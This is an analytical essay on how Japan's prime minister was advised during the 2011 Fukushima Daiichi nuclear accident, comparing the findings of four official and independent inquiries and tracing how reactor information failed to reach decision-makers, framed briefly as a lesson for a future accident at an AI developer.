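# Expert Advice to the Japanese Government in the 2011 Fukushima Nuclear Emergency, and What It Suggests for an Accident at an AI Developer

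## The accident and the people meant to advise the prime minister

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident began on 11 March 2011, when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and the tsunami that followed cut off the electricity at a six-reactor power plant on Japan's Pacific coast. Over the next four days, the fuel in three of the reactors melted, hydrogen explosions wrecked three reactor buildings, and radioactive material spread over land and sea. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned and operated the plant.

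During those days the prime minister, Naoto Kan, and a handful of ministers had to decide how far to move people away from the plant and what to press TEPCO to do inside it. They depended for advice on a regulator, a commission of safety experts and TEPCO, none of which had a clear view of what was happening in the reactors. Several later inquiries agree on most of what happened but disagree about why the advice was so poor and whether Kan's own intervention helped. A government responding to a fast-moving accident at an AI developer would also depend, at least at first, on what the company could tell it.

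### Why a reactor that has stopped still needs cooling

A nuclear reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in a chain reaction. At Fukushima Daiichi, that heat boiled water in the reactor core, the steam drove a turbine, and a condenser cooled by seawater turned the steam back into water, which returned to the core. Units 1, 2 and 3 were running when the earthquake struck at 14:46, and Units 4, 5 and 6 were shut down for maintenance. Sensors detected the shaking and triggered an automatic shutdown, which inserted control rods into the three running cores and stopped the chain reaction.

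The fuel kept giving off heat after the reactors shut down, because the fragments of split atoms left in it are radioactive and release heat as they decay. Cooling systems have to remove this decay heat for as long as it lasts, which normally takes electricity to drive pumps, or at least to open valves and read gauges. The plant had three sources of electricity: the outside grid, diesel generators on site, and batteries designed to last about eight hours.

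In *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) traced the loss of all three sources of power. The earthquake cut the grid connection, and the diesel generators started as designed. Then a wave with a run-up height of 14 to 15 metres came over seawalls built for 5.5 metres and flooded the buildings that housed most of the electrical equipment. Units 1 to 5 lost all alternating current, which is called a station blackout. In Units 1, 2 and 4 the water also reached the batteries and their connections, and within 10 to 15 minutes those units had no power of any kind. The operators of Units 1 and 2 could no longer read the water level or pressure in their reactors, and nobody had written a procedure for losing alternating and direct current together.

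The accident unfolded differently at each unit. Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, which pipes steam from the reactor through a tank of cold water outside the containment vessel, where it condenses and runs back into the core by gravity. After the earthquake the condenser cooled the reactor faster than the procedures allowed, so the operators were switching it off and on, and they had just switched it off when the tsunami arrived. Valves inside the containment vessel closed, as designed, when their control power failed. At 18:18 a few indicator lamps came back on and the operators tried to restart the condenser, but failed. Unit 1 had been without cooling since the tsunami.

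Units 2 and 3 had a different back-up, in which the reactor's own steam spins a small turbine that pumps water in. This system kept running at Unit 2, but nobody in the control room could tell. According to the IAEA, staff confirmed that it was running at 02:55 on 12 March, about 11 hours after the instruments failed, when a team that had reached the equipment room got its readings back to the site's response centre. Until then they assumed that cooling had stopped. At 21:01 on the first evening they warned the government that the fuel in Unit 2 would be out of the water by about 21:40, and this forecast led to the prime minister's first evacuation order, at 21:23. Unit 2 still had cooling at that point, but the fuel in Unit 1 was already melting. Unit 3 kept its batteries, and with them its instruments and some means of cooling, until the early hours of 13 March.

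Once cooling stops, events follow much the same order in each reactor. The water boils away until the top of the fuel is exposed. The exposed fuel heats up, its metal casing reacts with steam to produce hydrogen, and the fuel begins to melt. Steam and hydrogen raise the pressure, first in the reactor vessel and then in the containment vessel around it, which is the main barrier between the fuel and the outside world. Operators can lower the pressure in the containment vessel by venting, which means deliberately releasing gas, but this also releases some radioactivity. Hydrogen that leaks into the surrounding building can explode.

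Pressure also makes it harder to get water into a reactor. Fire engines could pump water in only when the pressure inside was below about 0.8 megapascals, but at 20:07 workers inside the Unit 1 building read a gauge that showed about 7. At 23:50 they got their first pressure reading from Unit 1's containment, and it was already above the design maximum.

The times below, except that of the declaration, come from *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012). The Diet, Japan's parliament, appointed the commission to investigate the accident. The times for fuel damage are estimates from TEPCO's later computer analysis.

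| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 March, 14:46 | Earthquake; Units 1 to 3 shut down automatically |
| 11 March, 15:37 | Peak of the tsunami |
| 11 March, about 18:50 | Fuel damage begins in Unit 1 |
| 11 March, 19:03 | The government declares a nuclear emergency |
| 12 March, 15:36 | Hydrogen explosion in the Unit 1 building |
| 13 March, about 10:40 | Fuel damage begins in Unit 3 |
| 14 March, 11:01 | Hydrogen explosion in the Unit 3 building |
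| 14 March, 13:25 | Operators conclude that Unit 2's cooling system has stopped |
| 14 March, about 19:20 | Fuel damage begins in Unit 2 |
| 15 March, about 06:00 | Hydrogen explosion in the Unit 4 building; part of Unit 2's containment fails |

Unit 4 had not been running, and its hydrogen came from Unit 3, flowing backwards through a gas-treatment system. Unit 2 was the last of the three reactors that had been running to lose its cooling, and it released a large amount of radioactive material on the morning of 15 March. Workers had tried and failed to vent it, and they began injecting seawater only at 19:54 on 14 March, about half an hour after the fuel damage began.

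### The advisory system as planned

The Diet passed the *Act on Special Measures Concerning Nuclear Emergency Preparedness* (1999) in response to an uncontrolled chain reaction that year at a fuel fabrication plant run by the company JCO. The Act required every operator to write an emergency plan for each of its sites and to put the person who ran the site in charge of emergency preparedness there. At Fukushima Daiichi this was the site superintendent.

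The government committee, an inquiry set up by the cabinet, described how the system was supposed to work in the chapter *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies* of its December 2011 interim report. The process began with the operator, which had to give the authorities two kinds of notice. An Article 10 notice was an early warning, required, for example, when a running reactor lost all alternating current for five minutes or more. TEPCO's plan gave the superintendent a target of 15 minutes to fax it to everyone concerned. An Article 15 report was for the emergency itself, for instance when a boiling water reactor had lost its normal water supply and none of its emergency systems could inject any. The trigger therefore came well before a release, which is slightly at odds with Article 2 of the Act. That article defines a nuclear emergency as a situation in which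 an abnormal level of radiation or radioactive material has already escaped the site.

Both notices went to the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), the ministry that also promoted nuclear power. NISA had to judge at once whether the event was an Article 15 emergency and pass the information on to the prime minister's staff, the local authorities and others. If it was, NISA had to draft the public notice and the evacuation instructions for local governments, and report to the METI minister. Three senior officials would finalize the drafts, the minister would take them to the prime minister, and the prime minister would declare the emergency. The declaration made him head of a Nuclear Emergency Response Headquarters, with the minister as his deputy and NISA's director-general running its secretariat.

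Expert advice came from the Nuclear Safety Commission, a small body of commissioners in the Cabinet Office. Article 20(6) of the Act required the Commission as a body to advise the prime minister when he asked as head of the headquarters. But its chairman and his deputy answered Kan's questions on the spot and got their colleagues' approval afterwards for advice that fell under that article. The Commission could also call in a panel of outside specialists. It asked 25 of them to come on 11 March, but only four arrived because of traffic after the earthquake.

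Planners had set up an Off-site Center in the town of Okuma, about 5 km from the reactors, with dedicated lines, a satellite link and videoconferencing to government offices. The government, prefecture, towns and operator would send people there to form a joint council. To prevent confusion from competing sources of information, only this council was to compile information locally once an emergency began. By about 02:00 on 12 March, Kan had concluded that the local headquarters at the center was not functioning.

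In this chain, only the people at the plant were supposed to run the reactors. TEPCO's plan left specific decisions to the site superintendent, who could exceed his normal powers if the emergency required it. The company's head office in Tokyo, under its president, would give guidance when needed, find equipment and deal with the authorities.

Two details of this arrangement, both in the interim report, matter for what came next. First, NISA's director-general, the country's chief nuclear regulator, was supposed to be in two buildings at once. He was to head the secretariat in METI's annex, but an arrangement of August 2007 also required him to go to the crisis centre beneath the prime minister's office after any strong earthquake in a prefecture with a nuclear plant. Second, TEPCO expected to deal with NISA and had no plan for briefing the prime minister's office directly or for keeping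 staff there.

### The people

Nine people recur throughout the events.

- Naoto Kan was prime minister, and from the evening of 11 March head of the emergency headquarters.
- Yukio Edano, the chief cabinet secretary, announced the government's decisions to the press.
- Banri Kaieda was METI minister, and so NISA's political superior and Kan's deputy in the headquarters.
- Goshi Hosono, a special adviser to the prime minister, was one of those who telephoned the plant directly.
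- Nobuaki Terasaka was director-general of NISA.
- Haruki Madarame chaired the Nuclear Safety Commission.
- Ichiro Takekuro held the senior TEPCO rank of "fellow"; the company sent him to explain the situation to Kan, and he ended up staying as its liaison.
- Masataka Shimizu was TEPCO's president and, under the company's plan, chief of its emergency centre in Tokyo.
- Masao Yoshida was site superintendent at Fukushima Daiichi.

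### The emergency declaration

The system first had to produce the declaration on the first afternoon, and the early steps went quickly. The tsunami peaked at 15:37. Yoshida's Article 10 notice went out at about 15:42, as soon as the five-minute rule allowed. The notice mistakenly included Units 4 and 5, which had not been operating, along with Units 1 to 3. TEPCO corrected this only on 24 April, but the mistake had no consequences. NISA passed the news on, and the Nuclear Safety Commission heard at 15:59 and was in an extraordinary meeting a minute later.

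At 16:36 TEPCO judged that Units 1 and 2 were in an Article 15 emergency, and at about 16:45 it told NISA. The judgement was a precaution. The operators had no way of seeing the water level, so they assumed that cooling had been lost, which was correct for Unit 1.

Kan had meanwhile started asking his own questions. The government committee's final report of July 2012 gives the fullest account of the next two hours, in a chapter also titled *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*. At about 17:00 Kan called Terasaka up from the crisis centre and asked him to explain the state of the plant. Terasaka had only partial information. He knew that the emergency diesel generators had failed, but when Kan asked where in the plant they were, he could not say.

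Kan then asked for someone from TEPCO, and the company sent Takekuro with three colleagues. They had no detailed information from the site either, so they explained in general terms that if things got worse, water levels would drop and the fuel would be damaged fairly quickly. The batteries powering the core cooling systems of Units 1 to 3 would last about eight hours, and by then the plant would need another source of power. TEPCO was arranging for generator trucks.

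The eight-hour figure was accurate for the plant's design but badly wrong for Unit 1 that afternoon, because the unit's batteries had failed soon after the flooding began. No one in the room had any way of knowing this. TEPCO later estimated that the fuel in Unit 1 started to come out of the water at about 18:10, roughly an hour after the prime minister heard that eight hours remained.

NISA was checking TEPCO's report, and at about 17:35 its vice director-general, Eiji Hiraoka, and other officials obtained Kaieda's approval for a declaration. According to the interim report, Kaieda was at the prime minister's office about seven minutes later. Terasaka joined him there, and Kaieda asked Kan to approve the declaration. Kan first wanted to know whether the reactors could explode or melt, how the accident was likely to develop, and what the power output of each unit was. The NISA officials took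 the lead in answering, but they had no definite answer to many of the questions. They also could not immediately answer his questions about the Act and the regulations under it, because they had not brought the texts.

The discussion broke off at about 18:12 for a meeting of party leaders and resumed after that meeting ended at about 18:17. Kan approved the declaration by 18:30. The government issued it at 19:03, and Edano announced it to the press at about 19:45.

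The declaration came two hours and eighteen minutes after TEPCO's report. NISA's checks and the minister's approval took about 50 minutes, and the two rounds of questioning took around 40. At least another half hour passed after Kan had agreed. The party leaders' meeting took five minutes, though it looks like the worst of the delays because the prime minister left a nuclear emergency to talk to the opposition.

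Whether Kan should have asked his questions when he did depends partly on whether one follows the Act or the emergency manual that NISA had compiled. Hiraoka's group had explained to Kaieda that under the Act the prime minister, once he had the minister's report, "shall immediately issue" the declaration. The manual said he was to declare an emergency if he deemed it necessary. Under the Act's stricter wording, Kan had no decision to make, because the operator's inability to confirm that water was reaching the cores was sufficient grounds, whatever each unit's output in megawatts. He could have approved the declaration shortly after Kaieda arrived and asked his questions afterwards. Assuming the same half hour of formalities, the declaration would have come about 45 minutes sooner.

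But these were reasonable questions from someone about to take charge of the response, and it was the officials' job to know the answers. The plan had also left him with no one better to ask. According to the interim report, Article 20(6) made the Nuclear Safety Commission responsible for advising the head of the headquarters, and there was no headquarters until Kan made the declaration. Madarame came to the building at about 18:00 for the headquarters' first meeting, and joined the discussions with Kan and his ministers only later in the evening.

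The delay probably made no difference to the reactors. Yoshida did not need a declaration to act, and his staff were already looking for ways to restore power and get water into the cores. The delay may have mattered more to people living nearby, because the power to order an evacuation came with the declaration. But the national government issued its first evacuation order two hours and twenty minutes after the declaration, so an earlier declaration would not necessarily have moved anyone sooner. Fukushima Prefecture had already ordered a smaller evacuation half an hour before the national order.

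At about 20:30 Kan went down to the crisis centre to take charge. He found it too noisy and crowded to work in, so he moved to a smaller room on its mezzanine with Edano, Kaieda, Hosono and a few others. Madarame, Hiraoka and Takekuro joined them there. No law provided for such a group, but many of the government's decisions about the accident now came from it. The group moved up beside Kan's office on the evening of 12 March. The committee's interim report calls it "the fifth floor", which is a convenient name, although most of the first day's discussions took place below ground. By about 12 March Kan's secretary was asking METI for officials who could explain the situation to him precisely. The ministry chose Masaya Yasui, until then the head of its energy conservation and renewables department. According to the final report, he took over from the senior NISA officials in the room on the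 afternoon of the 13th.

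## Five explanations of why the advice failed

Kan's cabinet set up the first inquiry into the accident on 24 May 2011, and by July 2012 four bodies had published full reports. Each began partly because its founders expected the others to be biased, according to *Lessons From Fukushima* (2013), an article that compares the four. Each also gave its own explanation of why the prime minister was so badly advised, and Kan and the people around him had a fifth.

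### Who investigated, and what they could find out

Kan pushed for the government committee. As health minister in 1996, he had started an inquiry into blood products contaminated with HIV. That inquiry put much of the blame on how officials in his own ministry worked, and he wanted something similar for Fukushima. The chairman he appointed, Yotaro Hatamura, was an emeritus professor at the University of Tokyo and an expert on how accidents and failures happen. Hatamura heard witnesses in private because he thought public hearings would make it harder to learn anything new.

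The opposition parties did not trust the government to investigate itself. The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), whose governments had promoted the building of every reactor in the country, also feared that Kan's party would use the inquiry to blame it. The LDP and two smaller parties submitted the bill that led to the Diet commission. Its chairman was Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a medical doctor and former president of the Science Council of Japan. The commission held its 19 meetings in public and could ask the Diet to use its powers to obtain documents. It had to do so after NISA failed to respond to several requests.

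Yoichi Funabashi, a former editor-in-chief of the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun*, conceived the independent commission and set it up under a new think tank, the Rebuild Japan Initiative Foundation, which took no donations from anyone directly involved in the accident. Kurokawa led this inquiry too, until he left for the Diet commission and Koichi Kitazawa, a former head of the Japan Science and Technology Agency, took over. The team had more than thirty members, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2014), which published an English edition of the findings. But TEPCO's top executives refused to be interviewed or hand over documents, so the team relied heavily on the government committee's interim report for events inside the plant. Agreement between these two inquiries about what happened to the reactors is therefore only one piece of evidence.

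TEPCO investigated itself, with a committee of eight employees and a panel of seven outside experts to check their work. In its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012), the company wrote that the panel had checked whether the facts rested on objective evidence. But the panel's chairman, Genki Yagawa, compared the panel to a private tutor whom TEPCO had hired and who had no authority. He had not attended any of the interviews or seen the recording of the video conference in which Kan discussed a withdrawal from the plant.

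| Inquiry | Members | Interviews | Access to TEPCO | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government committee | 12 | almost 800 | Staff interviews and video-conference records; no power to compel | July 2012 |
| Diet commission | 10 | 1,167 people | Could seek documents through the Diet's powers | July 2012 |
| Independent commission | 7 at the start | more than 300 | Executives refused to cooperate | February 2012 |
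| TEPCO | 8 | about 600 | Its own staff and records | June 2012 |

### The Diet commission: collusion, then interference

The Diet commission traced the bad advice to the years before the accident. In its executive summary, the commission called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The regulators were committed to the idea that nuclear plants were safe, so they were reluctant to make new rules. Neither they nor TEPCO prepared for a severe accident, and when one came, NISA could not play the leading role that the Act gave it.

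On this account, NISA's failure led to Kan's interference. For instance, TEPCO told NISA that it was working on venting Unit 1, but the commission could not confirm that the news reached METI's senior officials or the prime minister's office. Kan's group lost faith in TEPCO and began telephoning its head office and the plant directly, and on 12 March Kan flew to the site. This disrupted the planned chain of command. TEPCO's managers, who were used to leaving final responsibility to the government, ended up relaying what the prime minister's office wanted when they should have been supporting the engineers at the plant.

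The commission thought Kan should have left the reactors to TEPCO and concentrated on mobilising every organisation in the country that could help. It also wrote that public safety should not depend on the ability and judgement of whoever happens to be prime minister.

The two halves of this explanation are hard to reconcile. The commission concluded that, given the poor training and preparation, nobody could have changed the course of events once the plant had lost all power. Yet in a passage quoted in *Lessons From Fukushima*, it also found that the intervention by the prime minister's office "contributed to the worsening of the accident". If nobody could have changed the course of events by then, it is unclear what the intervention made worse.

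The commission's formal conclusion blames organisations and rules, which a parliament can change. Kurokawa goes further in his preface, writing that the fundamental causes lay in Japanese culture, including "our reflexive obedience", and that other Japanese people in the same posts might well have produced the same result.

### The government committee: plans that ruled out a combined disaster

The government committee focused more on the design of the emergency system than on anyone's motives. Its concluding chapter, *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, starts with the emergency manual. The people who wrote the manual assumed that the Off-site Center would work. They had not considered an earthquake that would damage roads and telephone lines during a nuclear emergency, and nobody planning for severe accidents had considered several reactors failing at once. The center's official substitute was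 the city hall in Minamisoma, but officials there were already using the whole building to deal with the earthquake. NISA asked for a review of combined disasters only three days before the earthquake.

When the center failed, its work fell to the prime minister's office, which had neither the staff nor the equipment to gather facts about a reactor. Kan's group made matters worse by meeting on the fifth floor instead of in the basement crisis center, where the ministries were supposed to pool their information. Nobody invited the senior officials of the ministry responsible for SPEEDI, the computer system for forecasting the spread of radioactive material, so the group discussed evacuation without the system. TEPCO's head office had a video link to the plant the whole time, but nobody on the fifth floor learned of it until 15 March.

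The government committee also criticised individuals. It thought Kan should have declared the emergency first and asked about the details later. When he asked a technical question about seawater and the experts present gave no clear answer, the committee wrote that "None of them assumed the job of an expert." It proposed that in such cases the government should follow what the operator is doing and give orders only if the response is inadequate. A government can apply this rule only if it knows what the operator is doing, and the committee's main finding was that Kan's office did not.

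The committee said much less about why the planning was so poor. It noted a "myth of safety" among the operators and the government, but *Lessons From Fukushima* faults it for not explaining where the myth came from or discussing the close ties between officials and the industry. The gap is surprising, given what the LDP had feared. The committee, which Kan had appointed, was lenient toward earlier governments and fairly critical of Kan. The commission that the opposition had demanded was harder on Kan's office, but it was also the harshest critic of the regulatory system that LDP governments had shaped.

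### The independent commission: Kan's style and a loss of trust

The independent commission paid the most attention to the people at the prime minister's office, and interviewed Kan, the main ministers and the senior officials who had gathered there. In *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, the report of a follow-up inquiry, Suzuki recalls that the commission concluded that decisions depended too much on Kan personally and that his office had micromanaged the accident. Some people called this the "Naoto Kan Risk". Overall, the commission judged that the office's involvement almost always either had no effect or caused needless confusion and stress, which raised the risk of making things worse.

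The commission also identified causes other than Kan's temperament. The manuals were based on poor assumptions, and before 15 March nobody had given Kan a practical explanation of them or of the law behind them. TEPCO and NISA had communicated so badly that his group stopped trusting them. The group was also frightened because its members believed a much larger catastrophe was possible unless someone acted quickly.

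The commission credited Kan with two decisions, both on 15 March. He refused to let TEPCO withdraw everyone from the plant, which he believed it was about to do, and he set up the Integrated Headquarters inside the company's head office. The commission could not establish whether TEPCO had meant to withdraw everyone, so it is less clear that Kan deserves credit for the refusal than for the headquarters. Suzuki writes that the headquarters had no legal basis but improved the flow of information and helped the government organise its response.

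The commission believed that decades of official reassurance lay behind all this. Funabashi's review had found that regulators were complacent and reluctant to alarm the public, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Japan's mistakes* (2012). The commission also pointed out that the regulators had far less money and technical knowledge than the power companies. One of its proposals was an independent body that would evaluate science and technology and could advise the prime minister in a crisis.

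Its evidence is strongest on the prime minister's office and weakest on the plant. The investigators never spoke to Yoshida or anyone else at TEPCO who had been in charge there, so they could describe how the orders from Tokyo came about much better than what happened when the orders reached the plant.

### TEPCO: an unforeseeable wave and political instructions

TEPCO accepted that the plant was not ready for the tsunami but argued that nobody could have anticipated one of that size. Its safety measures had passed the government's inspections. It also complained that NISA had never told it about American guidance on severe accidents, issued after the September 2001 attacks, which might have helped limit the accident. The Diet commission agreed that the accident might have been preventable if NISA had passed on the guidance and TEPCO had adopted it.

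TEPCO said that it had little information to give because the plant had lost its electricity, and that it had properly passed on what it had. The trouble came from the improvised arrangements in Tokyo. TEPCO's staff took the "mood, statements and behavior" of people in the prime minister's office for decisions, and these went straight into the response at the plant. As a result, people were making decisions about the site without understanding conditions there, and from places where they could not find out.

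This part of TEPCO's case is close to what the Diet commission found, but more carefully worded. Yagawa had advised the company to tone down its criticism of Kan, so the employees who investigated may have held a stronger view than they published.

TEPCO soon gave up its claim about the tsunami. In October 2012 it admitted for the first time that the disaster could have been prevented, and in December a member of its reform task force accepted the Diet commission's findings about the company's poor safety culture and collusive ties with regulators. *Lessons From Fukushima* reports no similar change in TEPCO's position on the political instructions.

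Some of the mistakes at the plant had little to do with politicians. The government committee compared Fukushima Daiichi with Fukushima Daini, a neighbouring TEPCO plant hit by the same tsunami. Staff at Daini generally made sure a replacement water supply worked before switching to it. At Daiichi's Unit 3, operators shut down a working cooling system before they had a replacement ready, and the reactor got no water for more than six hours. Daini still had outside power, which made the work there much easier. The committee acknowledged this but still judged the response at Daiichi inappropriate.

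### Kan and his aides: the experts had no answers

Kan gave evidence to all three outside inquiries. His defence is that he took over because his advisers could not do their job. He told the government committee that he flew to the plant because he was not getting enough information and needed to talk to Yoshida directly, and that he had found the meeting productive. The independent commission found that his whole group had come to the same view: "There is no choice but to do it ourselves."

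The best support for this comes from inquiries that criticised Kan. The government committee found that NISA could not at first send anyone expert enough to explain how the accident would develop or what the government needed to do. Madarame, TEPCO's Takekuro and NISA's vice director-general were all in the room when Kan asked about seawater. Leaving technical matters to the experts is generally good advice, but it did not help Kan much when the experts in front of him did not answer.

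Kan's critics can reply that he was too ready to rely on his own judgement. He told the committee that he was proud of knowing more about nuclear power than any of his ministers. The committee also questioned whether he had to make the trip himself, when he could have sent somebody else and stayed at his post.

The Nuclear Safety Commission saw its job more narrowly than Kan did. On 13 March it recommended iodine tablets for people with radioactive contamination above a certain level, and was told it was too late to change the plan. It did not pursue the matter, reasoning that it was only an advisory body and "What should be advised is already advised." The government committee thought this showed a lack of responsibility. Such an adviser is of little use to a prime minister who does not know enough to notice when important advice is missing.

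### Where the explanations disagree

All five accept that the planned system broke down and that the people involved communicated badly. They disagree on five questions.

- Were the facts available? The government committee thought that TEPCO's head office had useful information that never reached the people making decisions. TEPCO maintained that there was little to be had and that it had passed on what it knew. The Diet commission put much of the blame on NISA for failing to collect and share information.
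- Was the advice sound? Kan's side holds that the experts were silent or wrong. The government committee largely agrees about the silence. But an expert can understand a problem perfectly well and still explain it badly, and the Diet commission's complaint about the seawater episode was that Kan's advisers had not properly explained why the water was needed.
- Did Kan's intervention do harm? The Diet commission and TEPCO thought so. The government committee thought it wrong in principle but found that it had little influence on what workers at the plant actually did. The independent commission thought it mostly useless or harmful, with the exceptions of 15 March.
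- Could the radiation forecasts have guided the evacuation? The government committee thought they could, even without knowing how much radioactive material was escaping, and the Diet commission thought they could not. Accounts of the independent commission's view conflict. *Lessons From Fukushima* reads its report as accepting that the forecasts might have been useful if they had reached the prime minister's office. Suzuki writes that it concluded they could not be a yardstick for ordering evacuations when the type and amount of the release were unknown.
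- Was regulatory capture the root cause? Capture means that a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public, and the Diet commission saw it as the underlying problem. The independent commission put more weight on the safety myth and on regulators who were short of resources and unsure of their roles, while the government committee did not discuss collusion. If the Diet commission is right, replacing Kan or his advisers on 11 March would have made little difference, because whoever took their places would have inherited the same lack of preparation.

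## Why the prime minister's office lacked facts about the plant

TEPCO claimed it had little to tell the government, while the government committee thought the company had failed to pass on what it knew. These accounts can be tested because the committee used TEPCO's notes and video-conference records to work out who knew what and when, often to the minute.

A reactor reading passed through four offices before it reached Kan and the group around him. Operators in the control room telephoned it to the site's response centre, in an earthquake-resistant building elsewhere on the grounds, where Yoshida and about 400 staff had gathered. From there it went to TEPCO's head office in Tokyo, then to NISA's response centre in the METI annex, and then to the crisis centre under the prime minister's office.

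### What the operators could see

A computer system normally displayed the readings and valve positions of every unit on large screens at the site's response centre and at head office, but it lost power after the tsunami. *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, a chapter of the committee's interim report, describes how staff relayed the readings without it. The operators of Units 1 and 2 read what they could by flashlight and emergency lighting, then phoned in the readings on fixed lines because the plant's internal mobile phones had also failed. A member of the operations team took the call and wrote the important figures on a whiteboard. His section chief then read them out over a microphone to those at Yoshida's table and, through a video link, to head office.

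Yoshida wanted to know the water level and pressure before anything else. But the instruments needed batteries, and the site had no spares. By late afternoon his staff had found four in contractors' offices and taken two more from buses.

At 16:42 the Unit 1 water gauge started working again on its own, and it kept working for 14 minutes. The operators wrote the times and levels on the panel beside it. The level dropped by 60 cm before the reading disappeared. TEPCO's reports to the government changed as the gauge started and stopped working. Yoshida reported an Article 15 emergency at 16:45, withdrew the report at 16:55 because he had a water level again, and reinstated it at 17:12 when he no longer had one. The committee thought the withdrawal questionable, since the level was falling the whole time.

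Those 14 minutes were enough for the site's engineers to calculate, at 17:15, that the fuel in Unit 1 would begin to come out of the water in about an hour. TEPCO's later analysis put the time at 18:10, very close to their estimate. Head office apparently heard the estimate over the video link. The estimate would have corrected Takekuro and his TEPCO colleagues, who at roughly the same time were telling Kan that the cooling systems had batteries for eight hours.

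Nobody at head office or in the site's response centre realised that the water would not have fallen as it did if the isolation condenser had been working. The operators suspected that the condenser had failed, but they could not convey this by telephone. At 18:18 they reported opening two of its valves, and the response centre took this to mean that the condenser was running. Nobody asked why the valves had been shut or for how long.

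Seven minutes later the operators closed one of the valves again, because they had seen little steam and feared the condenser's tank was low on water. None of them had ever run the condenser before that day. The shift supervisor later testified that he had told the response centre he was afraid the condenser was not working. The man who took his call remembered hearing that the operators had started it and that the tank might need refilling. The supervisor could not recall saying outright that his team had shut it off.

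So staff at the site and head office continued to believe that Unit 1 had cooling. Head office reported this to NISA's response centre through the official channel, which worked as planned but delivered wrong information.

### The video link

Head office could follow the discussion at Yoshida's table almost from the start, but its leaders were away. According to the chapter *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies* in the committee's final report, President Shimizu was in western Japan and the chairman was abroad. Shimizu tried to get a seat on a military helicopter late that night, but the defence minister wanted the aircraft for earthquake relief, and Shimizu did not reach head office until about 09:00 on 12 March. Vice-president Sakae Muto, who ran the nuclear division, had left for Fukushima, and Akio Komori, a managing director, was in charge of the response.

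TEPCO also sent several people to NISA's response centre soon after the earthquake. When NISA wanted a figure, it asked them, and they rang head office. The interim report's version of *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies* gives the venting of Unit 1 as an example. NISA's staff asked repeatedly on 12 March how the preparations were going. The TEPCO people could not answer promptly, because Yoshida himself needed time to find out from his workers.

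NISA could have listened directly to the discussion at Yoshida's table over TEPCO's video link, but almost nobody at its response centre knew that the link existed. Nobody thought of bringing in one of TEPCO's terminals, and NISA did not send anyone to sit at TEPCO's head office. NISA staff at the Off-site Center had had access to the link since before dawn on 12 March, but the response centre got terminals only on 31 March, 20 days after the tsunami. NISA staff at the local headquarters had eventually told Tokyo to install them.

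Without the link, NISA's messages to TEPCO were mostly versions of "Send us accurate information, and send it quickly!" Its advice was often out of date by the time it arrived. Many of its orders were for things that staff at the site had already done or were about to do.

### Inside the prime minister's building

For security reasons, mobile phones did not normally work in the basement crisis centre. The fax lines were jammed because the ministries' officials there were also dealing with the earthquake and the tsunami. On the first evening, some of them got around this by sharing documents over a government server. The officials did not start getting information from TEPCO's head office through the company's staff in the room until 13 March, and senior TEPCO executives joined their main table around 20 March.

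Kan's group met separately from these officials. According to the final report, the group moved from the mezzanine to the fifth floor partly because of the phones and partly because it took too long to go up and report to Kan. The move helped the group but put it farther from the officials in the basement, who sent up information about the plant without being fully aware of what people on the fifth floor were discussing or deciding. The separation also affected the experts. Madarame sat with the ministers, but the head of his commission's secretariat, Akihiko Iwahashi, at first had no permission to join them and waited in another room in the basement.

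The group therefore relied heavily on Takekuro. TEPCO had not planned for him to stay, so for a while he and his colleagues had only the mobile phones they had brought. Everyone else in the room assumed that, because he was from TEPCO, he would know what was happening at the plant. When he did not, Hosono, Edano and Kan rang Yoshida themselves.

At 15:36 on 12 March the Unit 1 building exploded, injuring five workers. Takekuro, his company's most senior man at the prime minister's office, learned of it from a television report, as did the rest of the group. Staff at the company's head office could see and hear the site's response centre. Even Yoshida relied that afternoon on television footage of white smoke coming from Unit 1's exhaust stack as part of his evidence that venting had worked.

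That night Takekuro went back to head office and told his colleagues that this had to improve. The next morning TEPCO sent three liaison staff to the prime minister's office with fax machines and computers, and the committee found that information flowed better afterwards. On the morning of 14 March the NISA and TEPCO people, who had been waiting on the fifth floor between meetings, moved to a second-floor room that had telephones and, soon afterwards, TEPCO's fax machines.

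TEPCO made the repair overnight, after one complaint, with three people and some office equipment. It could presumably have done the same on the evening of 11 March if anyone had realised that Takekuro would be staying. Even then, the ministers had no video link until the Integrated Headquarters opened inside TEPCO on 15 March.

### Sources outside TEPCO

Under the plan, the government had other ways to find out what was happening. NISA kept inspectors at the plant, and all seven were there when the earthquake struck, along with one other NISA employee. Three inspectors left to open the local headquarters at the Off-site Center, and the other five people stayed in the building that housed Yoshida's response centre.

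They were in the room next to his, and could easily have learned what TEPCO knew about Unit 1's condenser and asked about it. The committee found no evidence that they gave any advice or direction, and concluded in *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS* that their presence had not contributed to the response. They used a satellite telephone in a vehicle parked outside to pass on what TEPCO gave them, until rising radiation prevented them from reaching it. At about 05:00 on 12 March, with the consent of a NISA official in Tokyo, all five left for the Off-site Center.

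NISA then had nobody at the plant for more than 26 hours, during which Unit 1 exploded. Before dawn on 13 March, Kaieda ordered NISA to send people to supervise the pumping of water into the reactors, and four inspectors returned at about 07:40. They took check sheets from TEPCO staff and reported the contents about once an hour on telephones borrowed from TEPCO. They never left the building to look at the pumping. After the Unit 3 explosion on 14 March, they asked the local headquarters whether they should leave, got no definite answer, and left at about 17:00, about two hours before the fuel in Unit 2 began to melt.

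The inspectors who left the plant were understandably afraid, although two inspectors at Fukushima Daini stayed at their posts throughout. The government also lost less information than one might expect when they left, because while at the plant they had mostly sent Tokyo TEPCO's own figures by a slower route.

The Off-site Center was supposed to gather everything in one place, but it failed almost at once. The earthquake cut its power and broke the pump that fed its emergency generator. When the small reserve tank ran dry, most of the staff moved to the building next door. The METI vice-minister who was to lead the local headquarters left Tokyo by car at about 17:00, got stuck in traffic, and arrived by helicopter around midnight. Power returned at about 01:00, and the staff moved back some time after 03:00. By then, Kan had concluded that the local headquarters was not working.

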